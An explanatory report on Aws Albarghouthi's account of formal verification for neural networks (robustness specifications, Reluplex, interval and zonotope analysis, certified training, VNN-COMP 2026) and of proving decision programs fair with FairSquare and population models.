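# Aws Albarghouthi on what formal guarantees can and cannot offer trustworthy machine learning

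## What a guarantee says, and why choosing the property is the hard part

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. A test runs the program on particular inputs, whereas a proof covers every input within the property's scope. Researchers first developed these methods for hand-written code. Over roughly the past fifteen years they have adapted them to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples and can fail in ways their builders did not foresee. Aws Albarghouthi (2021) explains the methods for students in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. He holds that researchers can prove useful properties of a network, but that nobody can state what full correctness would mean for typical tasks, and that choosing the property is harder than proving it.

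Albarghouthi came to machine learning from software verification, the subject of his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He also worked on UFO, a verification tool that won four gold medals at an international competition in 2013. He joined the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2015. In the university's *Albarghouthi joins computer sciences' renowned programming languages group*, he described his community's work as finding bugs or proving "that there are no bugs". In 2017 he and his colleagues published FairSquare, a tool for proving that decision-making programs are fair. His curriculum vitae lists these posts and papers, as well as a leave at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in 2023–24 and a role there as an Amazon Scholar from 2025. He remains an associate professor at Wisconsin, according to *Aws Albarghouthi*, a 2026 profile from PLDI, a leading conference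 on programming languages. In recent years he has concentrated on software for quantum computers.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function that takes in numbers, applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and returns numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel, returns one score per label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Most of the operations are affine steps, which multiply inputs by constants and add constants. Activation functions come between these steps. Without them, the whole network would be equivalent to a single affine step. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged: relu(x) = max(0, x). The smallest network in the textbook applies one affine step and then one ReLU, giving f(x) =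 max(0, 2x + 1).

A specification is a precise statement about such a function. Albarghouthi writes it in three parts, in a notation that resembles the one Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969:

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

A specification is true if, for every input x that meets the precondition, the output r meets the postcondition. For the small network above, the specification { 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 } r ← f(x) { r ≤ 3 } is true, since 2x + 1 never exceeds 3 on that range. If the postcondition were r ≤ 2, the specification would be false, because the input x = 1 gives 3. An input like this, which meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, is called a counterexample. One counterexample proves a specification false, but no number of successful trials can prove this one true, because the range from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many inputs.

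A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Complete verification, which the textbook also calls constraint-based, either proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time. Incomplete verification, which the textbook calls abstraction-based or approximate, is sound and faster, but it may fail to prove a true property, so a failed attempt doesn't settle whether the property holds. These terms describe how a method relates to the specification it is given, so a proof can be sound even when the specification is badly chosen.

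### Properties without a definition of the task

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always terminates and always returns the factorial of its input. This property is called functional correctness, which means that the program agrees with a mathematical definition that exists independently of it. No such definition exists for recognising cats in photographs or translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi calls proving functional correctness for these tasks "an unrealistic task". People use deep learning for them because they cannot define them precisely. More computing power would not make the proof possible, because the definition would still be missing.

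We can still state particular things that a good network should or should not do, and the textbook gives several families of these properties. Robustness means that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged, so that minor vandalism on a stop sign does not make a car miss it. Safety properties require that a system stay out of bad states, such as a factory robot exceeding its speed limit near workers. Consistency rules out answers that contradict one another or the physical world. For example, an image model should not report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output, so extra floor area should not lower the predicted price of a house.

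Even a property that sounds simple can go wrong in the precondition. Suppose an engineer wants to replace an image classifier f with a smaller, faster one, g, and prove the two equivalent. Without a precondition restricting the input, f and g would have to predict the same label everywhere. Two separately trained networks will almost never do so, and there is little reason to want them to, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. Albarghouthi's more practical version starts from a finite set of real images. For any two slightly brighter or darker variants of the same image, f must give the first variant the same label that g gives the second. The engineer can now hope for a proof, but must choose the images and decide how much their brightness may vary. The proof would give no assurance about a photograph that resembles none of those images.

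### The handwritten seven

The same choices arise in the property that researchers have studied most. Take a photograph of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Call the image c and its correct label y. Local robustness around c is the specification

{ ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε } r ← f(x) { class(r) = y }

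where class(r) is the label with the highest score. The precondition describes an epsilon-ball: all the images x within distance ε of c. Everything depends on how one measures distance, and the mathematical name for such a measure is a norm. The maximum norm (written ℓ∞) takes the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. Between the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) the changes are 1 and 2, so the maximum norm gives 2 and the Euclidean norm gives √5. (The textbook prints √3 here, a slip.)

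Suppose one pixel in the black background of the seven changes from 0 to 1, and any reader still sees a seven. The new image is at distance 1 from the original under both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm, but the balls of radius 1 under these norms contain very different sets of images. Albarghouthi points out that the maximum-norm ball includes the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a seven. It includes every possible image, because no pixel can change by more than 1. A network could satisfy a specification that requires the same label throughout this ball only by classifying every image as a seven.

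The Euclidean ball of radius 1 is far tighter. The squares of the changes can sum to at most 1, which allows one pixel to flip completely, four pixels to change by 0.5 each, or all 784 to change by 1/28, about 0.036. This suits the dot but is a poor fit for a change in lighting. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the maximum norm but 2.8 in the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean ball large enough to include that mild change in brightness also includes images in which seven pixels have gone from black to white, enough for a short false pen stroke. Each norm captures one kind of harmless change and handles the other poorly, so whoever writes the specification has to know which kind matters.

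Rotating the seven by a few degrees moves its strokes onto neighbouring pixels, many of which change between dark and bright. The rotated digit is then far from c by both measures, and a ball large enough to include it would also include many images that are not sevens. In the final chapter of the textbook, Albarghouthi uses rotations as an example of a transformation that these norms leave out, and notes that the norms may make little sense for text or source code. For a film review, the natural precondition is that someone has replaced words with synonyms ("delightful" with "enjoyable"), so the guarantee depends on the quality of the thesaurus. For a detector of malicious software, the natural precondition covers every program that does the same thing as the original and looks much like it, which a count of changed pixels or letters cannot express.

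A proof of local robustness covers only one image c, so every other image needs its own proof. It also does not always show that the prediction is correct. Early in the book, Albarghouthi gives a version whose postcondition, class(f(x)) = class(f(c)), compares two predictions without using the true label. If the network misclassifies a seven as a one, a proof of this version shows that it will keep doing so under every small change. A constant classifier, which returns "seven" for every input, satisfies this version around every image and at every radius, just as a pricing model that returns the same figure for every house is monotone. The version with the true label y in its postcondition rules out the constant classifier, which fails on every digit that is not a seven. But y comes from a person who looked at the image, and the proof in effect extends that one judgement to a region of nearby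 images. The proof is only as good as the assumption that the judgement holds throughout the region, an assumption that fails badly for the maximum-norm ball of radius 1.

### The aircraft controller and the domain expert

Albarghouthi says robustness has attracted so much work partly because it is generic: anyone can write it down without knowing much about the task. Writing a property for a real machine's controller requires knowing how that machine should behave. The textbook's main example is a collision-avoidance system for autonomous aircraft, which Katz and colleagues used in pioneering verification work in 2017. The network receives the speeds of the aircraft and of an intruder, two angles describing their relative positions, the distance between them and the previous action. It returns a score for each of five actions: left, strong left, right, strong right, or nothing. The system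 takes the action with the lowest score.

One of the properties is that if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. This expresses the simple idea that a distant, slow intruder is no cause for panic. But to choose the numbers, someone had to know which distances and speeds make an encounter harmless, and skill in logic doesn't provide that knowledge. An informal rule such as "if an intruder approaches from the left, turn right" must also be made precise before anyone can prove it. Someone has to define "from the left" as a range of angles and decide what distance counts as near.

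This formal statement also falls a little short of the intention. The aircraft takes the action with the lowest score, so a score below 1,500 for doing nothing does not guarantee that it does nothing, because another action could score lower. The property also places no constraint on the scores when an intruder is 55,000 feet away. Katz and colleagues checked a number of such properties, which Albarghouthi describes as important, though he notes that they do not cover all possible scenarios. He doubts that even an expert would catch every corner case. He counts himself among those who argue that "specification is harder than verification", and adds that the hard part is asking the right questions.

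Unlike the cat and translation examples, the aircraft network has a reference to check against, because its designers trained it as a compact replacement for a very large table of rules. In principle, the specification could be that the network agrees with the table. That would come closer to functional correctness than anything available for photographs, but it would also carry over any mistake in the table.

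Albarghouthi uses cases to support the claim that choosing the property is the hard part, but he offers no measure for comparing the difficulty of specification and proof. In his last chapter, he calls finding properties one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed, but he also describes the growing size of networks as an "incredible" challenge for the proof methods. A team may well have a good property for a very large network and no way to prove it. The cases do support a narrower claim. Better algorithms can shorten a proof, but someone who knows the domain has to choose the right distance for the aircraft or the right radius for the seven, and a better algorithm won't correct a mistake in that choice.

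Engineers who must certify aircraft software have run into the same difficulty. Liu, an engineer at the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, discusses the precondition in the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*. A certification case must specify the conditions under which a component will operate, and a counterexample outside those conditions is useless. The common practice is to record the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination in between. This treats the inputs as independent, but measurements of a physical environment are often strongly correlated, so the resulting box of allowed inputs includes many situations that never arise.

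Liu proposes replacing the box with the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Suppose two sensor readings each run from 0 to 1 but always stay within 0.1 of each other. The box has area 1, but the readings can fall only in a band of area 0.19. The hull lies inside that band, so using it removes at least 81 per cent of the box, along with any counterexamples in the removed part. Leading verification tools can handle such shapes directly, and Liu reports that the approach was effective in case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

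This meets part of Albarghouthi's complaint. It bases the precondition on evidence about the inputs instead of the usual convenient shape, and it does so for a working industrial problem. Someone who knows what the aircraft should do still has to supply the postcondition. One weakness of the hull is that it fills in the space between separate groups of data. If the training set covers two distinct flight regimes, the hull includes every blend of the two, whether or not an aircraft can fly that way. Blending would be worse for photographs, since the average of a seven and a two is a smudge with no correct label. Another weakness is that a smaller precondition means a smaller guarantee. When one of two correlated sensors breaks, its reading departs from the other's and the input leaves the hull, so the proof no longer applies when the crew might most want it to.

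## How properties are proved, and what limits the proof

Once an engineer has specified the precondition and postcondition, the remaining problem is mathematical. Complete methods search for a counterexample until they have ruled out every place one could be. Incomplete methods calculate a region that contains every possible output and check that the whole region is acceptable.

### Searching for a counterexample

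A complete verifier translates the network into equations and inequalities, then adds the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition. Any solution to this system is a counterexample. If the system has no solution, the specification is true. For the small network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) and the claim that r ≤ 3 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the system is

0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  v = 2x + 1,  r = relu(v),  r > 3

Only the ReLU is nonlinear, so the verifier encodes it as two cases: either v ≥ 0 and r = v, or v ≤ 0 and r = 0. In the first case, r > 3 would require x > 1, which the precondition forbids. In the second, r is 0, so it cannot exceed 3. Neither case has a solution, so the claim is true. With the false postcondition r ≤ 2, the first case would yield the counterexample x = 1.

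Each case contains only linear constraints, which standard algorithms solve efficiently, but there can be a very large number of cases. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be negative for some permitted network inputs and positive for others, and each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases. Thirty of them give 2³⁰ cases, about 1.07 billion. A solver can often avoid checking most of these. If its first three choices contradict each other, it can discard all 134 million cases that share them. It can also rule out cases by calculating rough bounds in advance. In the small network, v always lies between 1 and 3, so the solver has no choice to make.

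Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017 and used on the aircraft controller, delays splitting ReLUs into their two cases. It first ignores the ReLUs and solves the linear constraints alone. If these have no solution, neither does the full system, and the proof is finished. Otherwise, Reluplex looks for a ReLU that the solution violates and changes a value to repair it. Take the constraints x + y ≥ 2 and y = relu(x). The linear solver might return x = 0 and y = 2, which violates the second constraint because relu(0) is 0. Raising x to 2 repairs the ReLU and satisfies both constraints. Lowering y to 0 would also repair it, but would violate the first constraint, so the linear solver would have to run again. Such repairs can repeat endlessly, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases once the number of attempted repairs passes a set limit.

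Delaying the splits does not remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. A classic example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check that clause, because relu(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes whole 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, with extra units that reject any input strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample for such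 a network is a solution to the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Most of these proofs also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Because of this rounding, adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Albarghouthi cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who found that a network verified as robust over the real numbers may not be robust in floating-point arithmetic.

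The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of this. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has overturned a rival's proof only if it meets every constraint with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not valid for every implementation.

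### Calculating with whole sets of inputs

Abstract interpretation avoids the search by running the network once on a shape that contains all the permitted inputs. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number a lowest and a highest value. Adding the intervals [1, 5] and [100, 200] gives [101, 205]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. Because ReLU never decreases, its rule is

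relu([l, u]) = [relu(l), relu(u)]

so [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2]. An epsilon-ball in the maximum norm is already a box, which makes it a convenient starting point. To prove local robustness, the verifier checks that the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

Interval analysis takes little compute but doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, if y = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.5 and x is between 0 and 1, then y is always 0.5. Interval analysis gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and treats the two as independent, so it computes a range of [−1, 1] for their difference and [−0.5, 1.5] for y. Because that range extends below 0, the analysis cannot prove that y is above 0.

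Cutting the input range into smaller pieces helps. On the half from 0 to 0.5, y comes out as [0, 1], which still doesn't exclude 0. Cutting the range into quarters gives [0.25, 0.75] on every piece, and the proof succeeds. But cutting each of n inputs into four parts makes 4ⁿ pieces. A controller with five inputs needs 1,024 pieces, and a 784-pixel image needs 4⁷⁸⁴, a number with 473 digits.

A zonotope keeps some of the relations that intervals lose by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables. Let x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. Since x is never negative, both ReLUs return 0.5 + 0.5e, the subtraction cancels them, and y is exactly 0.5 without any cutting. The gain is smaller when x can be negative or positive. For x from −1 to 1, the textbook's rule encloses the bent ReLU line in a slanted parallelogram and gives each ReLU a new variable to cover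 the slack. These new variables do not cancel, so the bound on y is [0, 1], which is narrower than the intervals' [−0.5, 1.5] but still too wide.

Convex polyhedra fit more closely. Over the same range, the box around the ReLU line has area 2, the parallelogram has area 1, and the best polyhedron, a triangle, has area 0.5. But finding the lowest or highest value of a polyhedron requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it requires only summing coefficients.

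The best tools now combine the two families. They calculate bounds quickly on graphics processors, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate again. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. Such a tool can be complete, but in the worst case the number of pieces again grows exponentially.

### Training a network to suit the proof

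Instead of improving the verifier, one can train a network that is easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how bad the prediction for input x is when the correct label is y. Robust training replaces the loss at each training image with the worst loss in its epsilon-ball:

max L(θ, z, y) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

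Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training estimates it by attacking the network, but the estimate may be too low because a better attack might exist. Certified training runs interval analysis on the loss, obtains a range [l, u], and minimises u. The worst-case loss cannot exceed u, so a small u guarantees that the worst-case loss is also small.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the quantity being minimised. Interval analysis allows this calculation because its rules are ordinary formulas. ReLU, for instance, turns the pair (l, u) into (max(0, l), max(0, u)), which has a derivative except where l or u is 0. The same approach works for zonotopes, but not for polyhedra, because the linear-program solver provides no derivative.

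Albarghouthi says that networks trained this way tend to resist attacks better, and that abstract interpretation can prove that they do. These benefits are distinct, because a network can have a property that intervals cannot prove. In the example above, relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.5 always equals 0.5, but intervals can prove y > 0 only for a network that returns the constant 0.5 directly. Certified training favours networks whose properties can be proved this way.

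Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both benefits and the drawback in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They trained a "teacher" network against attacks, then trained a "student" of the same design to imitate it on attacked images while keeping the interval bound low. The student withstood a strong suite of attacks on 36.69 per cent of test images. A network trained to imitate a similar teacher only on unaltered images withstood them on 0.52 per cent, so the first benefit is real compared with training that ignores attacks. However, the main teacher withstood them on 41.99 per cent, so at this size of change, training for proof made the network somewhat less robust than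 training against attacks alone.

The second benefit is much clearer. The verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. It proved the student robust on 35.84 per cent of the test set. The trade-off was that the share of unaltered images classified correctly fell from 73.55 to 53.69 per cent.

The student misclassifies 46.31 per cent of the images before anyone alters them, and attacks succeed on another 17 per cent. Only 0.85 per cent are left undecided, with neither a successful attack nor a proof. A better verifier could therefore add at most 0.85 percentage points to this network's certified accuracy, and any larger gain would need a different network.

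Interval training alone gives even lower ordinary accuracy, 48.51 per cent. The leading methods for ReLU networks therefore minimise a weighted mixture of the attack loss and the interval bound. This mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier must check each image afterwards.

Networks designed to have a small, known Lipschitz constant do better at this radius. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If this holds for a network's scores in the maximum norm, an input change of ε can lower the winning score by at most Lε and raise a rival by at most Lε, so the prediction is safe as long as the gap between them exceeds 2Lε. Brau and colleagues emphasise that this certificate requires only a single run of the network, provided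 L has been kept small and known. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) presented one such network, SortNet, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network (CIFAR-10, radius 8/255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks only | 73.55% | about 0% |
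| Trained on the interval bound only | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Attack and interval training combined | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78 per cent by adding artificially generated training images. This is higher than any result in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, but well over half the test images still have no guarantee.

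### Provable networks exist but are hard to build

These low figures are not due to a shortage of suitable networks. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ, there is a network whose interval analysis is nearly exact. For every box of inputs, the calculated lowest and highest outputs are within δ of the true lowest and highest values of f. Baader and colleagues had shown this for ReLU networks, and the new theorem covers almost every activation function in practical use. So if a robust classifier exists for a task, some network makes the same classifications, and interval analysis can prove that network robust. People can still recognise a photograph after changes of 8/255, which suggests that such a classifier exists for CIFAR-10.

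The proof describes how to build the network. Stretching an activation function turns it into an approximate step. Subtracting one step from another gives a block, which equals 1 on a short range and 0 elsewhere. Adding enough blocks of the right heights produces a staircase that approximates f. With several inputs, the blocks become cells of a grid. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two inputs, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

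Wang and colleagues also showed that a cleverer construction is unlikely to avoid this problem. If one could quickly convert any network into an equivalent one with nearly exact intervals, a single interval run would give the approximate range of the original network's outputs. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, finding that range is harder than any NP-complete problem. The textbook describes the construction as "likely exponential". This result concerns the worst case, so training could still find provable networks for particular tasks, but the result gives no reason to expect that training will find an accurate one.

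Making a network harder to verify is easy by comparison. The program Relusplitter, which supplied one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs, which make more work for a verifier, without changing the network's output for any input.

### Scale since 2021

In 2021 Albarghouthi said that complete methods could handle networks with around 100,000 ReLUs, and that incomplete methods could handle up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. He warned that networks were growing toward billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and he saw no end to that growth.

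Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. In 2017 the aircraft-controller problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

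The 94 per cent overstates how much of the general problem these tools can solve. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple baseline solved 46 per cent of all the problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters but was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs the precondition leaves undecided.

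Verifiers are also programs, and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof of each property it declares true, so that an independent program could check the proof.

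A comparison in the same report isolates the effect of network width. Kaulen, one of the organisers, used certified training with a radius of 2/255 on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same type, one wider than the other. The wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37 against 83.54 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (60.28 against 66.04 per cent). The verifier also ran out of time on more of the wider network's images (14.33 against 6.58 per cent), an increase large enough to account for the entire drop in certified accuracy. At 8/255, where the networks were less accurate, widening made almost no difference to the timeouts.

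Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are still much harder to verify. The competition's robustness benchmark for them uses two image models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times larger. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers shrank the models and replaced one standard component, and they allowed pixels to change by only 1/255. The sentence benchmark uses a language model only to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers just the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards a zonotope-like method for large GPT models.

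Lipschitz networks are the main exception to the warning. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends their certificates to models with billions of parameters, which is possible because each certificate needs only one run of the network, not a search that grows with its size. Scaling the model up further with extra training data continued to raise ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. The certificates also cover only small changes under a norm, with all the weaknesses of that property, and builders must design the network for them from the start.

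Albarghouthi's warning has held for networks not designed with proof in mind. Verifiers can now handle many networks that they couldn't in 2017, but the largest models have grown faster than verifiers have improved, and no published result comes close to verifying a general-purpose language model.

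## Proving a program fair: the definition and the population model

Fairness usually concerns how a program treats groups of people, whereas local robustness concerns one input at a time. An auditor can rarely tell from one rejected applicant whether a hiring program is biased, and has to compare the rates at which it hires different groups. Those rates depend on who applies, so a proof of fairness needs a population model, a probability distribution over the people the program will evaluate.

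In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) preferred a distribution to a dataset because earlier definitions judged a program on a particular set of records, which might not represent the population. They imagined a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps built from census data, and requiring organisations to check their hiring software against it.

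### How FairSquare calculates a hiring rate

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, turned this idea into a working tool. FairSquare takes the code of the decision-making program, a population model and a definition of fairness. The specification has the same form as one for a neural network, except that the precondition is now a distribution and the postcondition is a statement about probabilities:

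{ v ~ population model } r ← program(v) { P(hired | minority) / P(hired | majority) > 1 − ε }

This is a group fairness property because it compares rates between groups. An engineer can restrict it to qualified applicants. Individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar outcomes, can also be written in this notation, but it is harder to prove because proving it requires reasoning about two runs of the program at once.

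In the paper's main example, the population model draws an ethnicity score, a college rank and years of experience for each applicant. Minority applicants tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. It does not use ethnicity as an input.

Three numbers define a point in three-dimensional space, so the majority applicants whom the program hires fill a region of it. Their probability is the region's volume, with each part weighted by how common such applicants are. The region has a slanted face, which makes this volume hard to calculate directly. For a box, one only has to multiply the probabilities that each number falls between its two limits.

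FairSquare uses a logic solver to find a box inside the region, adds the box's probability to a running total, and then looks for another box that doesn't overlap the first. The total never exceeds the true probability, so it is a lower bound. Filling the space outside the region in the same way gives an upper bound, because the probabilities inside and outside the region add up to 1. The tool stops when the bounds on the hiring ratio lie entirely on one side of the threshold, which always happens eventually unless the true ratio equals the threshold exactly. The boxes serve as a certificate that an outside party can check.

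In the example, the program hires about 19 per cent of majority applicants and 9 per cent of minority applicants. The ratio is 0.48, well below the chosen threshold of 0.9, so FairSquare proves the program unfair. The disparity arises because college rank acts as a proxy for ethnicity. If the program multiplies years of experience by five, the rates become 87 and 82 per cent, and FairSquare proves it fair. But the revised program hires about five times as many people, which few employers could do. A program that hired everyone would score exactly 1 under any population model, much as a constant classifier can satisfy a careless definition of robustness.

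### Thirty-nine problems, and what changed the verdicts

For the benchmarks, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 programs on a widely used income dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries. They added versions of two of the programs modified in women's favour, and paired all 13 with each of three population models. A program was fair if it gave women the high salary at more than 85 per cent of the rate for men. FairSquare decided 32 of the 39 problems within its 900-second time limit, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair.

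These programs were tiny. The largest decision tree had 44 conditions. The linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, used three to six variables. The largest neural network had three inputs and two hidden neurons, and FairSquare could not decide whether it was fair under any population model. The other four failures involved the two largest linear classifiers.

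The verdict often depended on the population model. Under the simplest model, which treated every attribute as independent of the others, FairSquare reached a verdict on 11 programs and proved them all fair. Under a model that included correlations between attributes, it proved six of those 11 unfair. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, but several were unfair because other inputs were correlated with it.

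The modified programs passed under all three models with little loss of accuracy. One of them gave women a 15 per cent chance of having a low-salary decision reversed, and its accuracy on the training data fell from 79 to 76 per cent.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced VeriFair, which estimates the same probabilities from random samples. VeriFair has a very small chance of giving a wrong answer, whereas FairSquare's method has none. Both guarantees hold only for the population model, so for most audits a mistake in that model is a far bigger worry than VeriFair's chance of error.

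### Repairing a hiring rule

In *Fairification*, a 2017 blog post, Albarghouthi used an even simpler example to explain how to repair an unfair program. The program hires applicants from colleges ranked 1 to 10 and rejects everyone else. In the population model, 10 per cent of applicants belong to a minority. College ranks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 for the majority and 15 for the minority. Both groups have a spread of 10, which this report takes to be the standard deviation. The definition of fairness, based on a US rule of thumb, requires the minority's hiring rate to be more than 80 per cent of the majority's.

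To repair the program, an engineer replaces its two limits with blanks. The tool then looks for values that make the program fair while changing few of its decisions. *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty*, by Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, describes how the tool draws a sample of inputs, finds the smallest repair that works on the sample, and then verifies the repaired program against the whole distribution. In the post's example, one possible repair is to accept ranks 1 to 15.

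| Ranks hired | Minority mean | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 15 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.72 |
| 1–15 | 15 | 50.7% | 41.9% | 0.83 |
| 1–15 | 20 | 50.7% | 28.0% | 0.55 |

The post gives the first ratio as about 0.6, which matches a calculation without the lower limit of 1. The original program fails either way, while the repaired program passes with a ratio of 0.83.

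The last row assumes the minority's mean rank is really 20. The proof is still correct for the population it assumes, but that population doesn't exist, and the employer is hiring minority applicants at barely half the majority's rate. The repaired program fails the fairness definition once the minority mean passes about 15.5, so a much smaller mistake would also make it unfair.

The shape of the distribution also affects whether the program counts as fair. The normal distribution used here gives 18 per cent of majority applicants and only 8 per cent of minority applicants a college rank below 1, which no college can have. The program rejects all these impossible applicants, which lowers the majority's hiring rate more than the minority's. Without them, the repaired program's ratio is 0.73 and it fails the fairness test. This mistake hardly matters in a blog post, but someone auditing a real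 employer could easily make it by choosing a normal distribution for convenience.

### Hopes for regulation, and checks on programs in use

Albarghouthi did not present the definition as settled. In the post he called formalising fairness "a deep philosophical problem", then joked that computer scientists love to formalise things that cannot be formalised. He added that he did not claim to have picked the best definition or repair. In an interview quoted by the Associated Press (2017), he said correctness was becoming "fuzzier and fuzzier" as programs took on tasks where the right answer is a matter of moral debate. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, an earlier version of the FairSquare paper, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) say they do not aim to add to the debate over definitions.

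He nevertheless saw a "silver lining" in automated decisions, because people can analyse, debug and fix a program. Smith (2017), in *UW-Madison researchers tackle bias in algorithms*, reported that the project had won a $1 million grant from the US National Science Foundation and that Albarghouthi hoped FairSquare would become "a regulatory tool". Its benchmarks were far from regulatory use, and it needs the program's code, which Smith noted vendors are often reluctant to share. In the same article, FairSquare co-author Samuel Drews asked who decides what is fair.

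An alternative is to check the program while it is in use, on real applicants instead of a population model. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's *Fairness-Aware Programming* (2019) presents a Python library that lets programmers state a fairness requirement in their code and monitors whether the program's decisions meet it. They point out that the people a program is used on may differ from those in its training data.

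Monitoring would catch the mistake in the last row of the table, but not immediately. After 100 applicants, only about ten of them from the minority, chance could easily explain the gap. After 1,000, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.40 to 0.76, entirely below 0.8. By then the employer would have hired about 13 fewer minority applicants than the rule requires. A proof can prevent this harm if its population model is right. Monitoring needs no population model, but it detects the harm only after it has begun.

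*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitoring approach with monitors that update an estimate of a system's bias after every observation and attach an error bound to it. These monitors don't need the system's code, but they assume that it behaves as a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of its next step depend only on its current state. One version guarantees that its error bounds hold at all times together. The other gives a weaker guarantee, for each moment separately, so an auditor who checks the estimate repeatedly could eventually see a false alarm.

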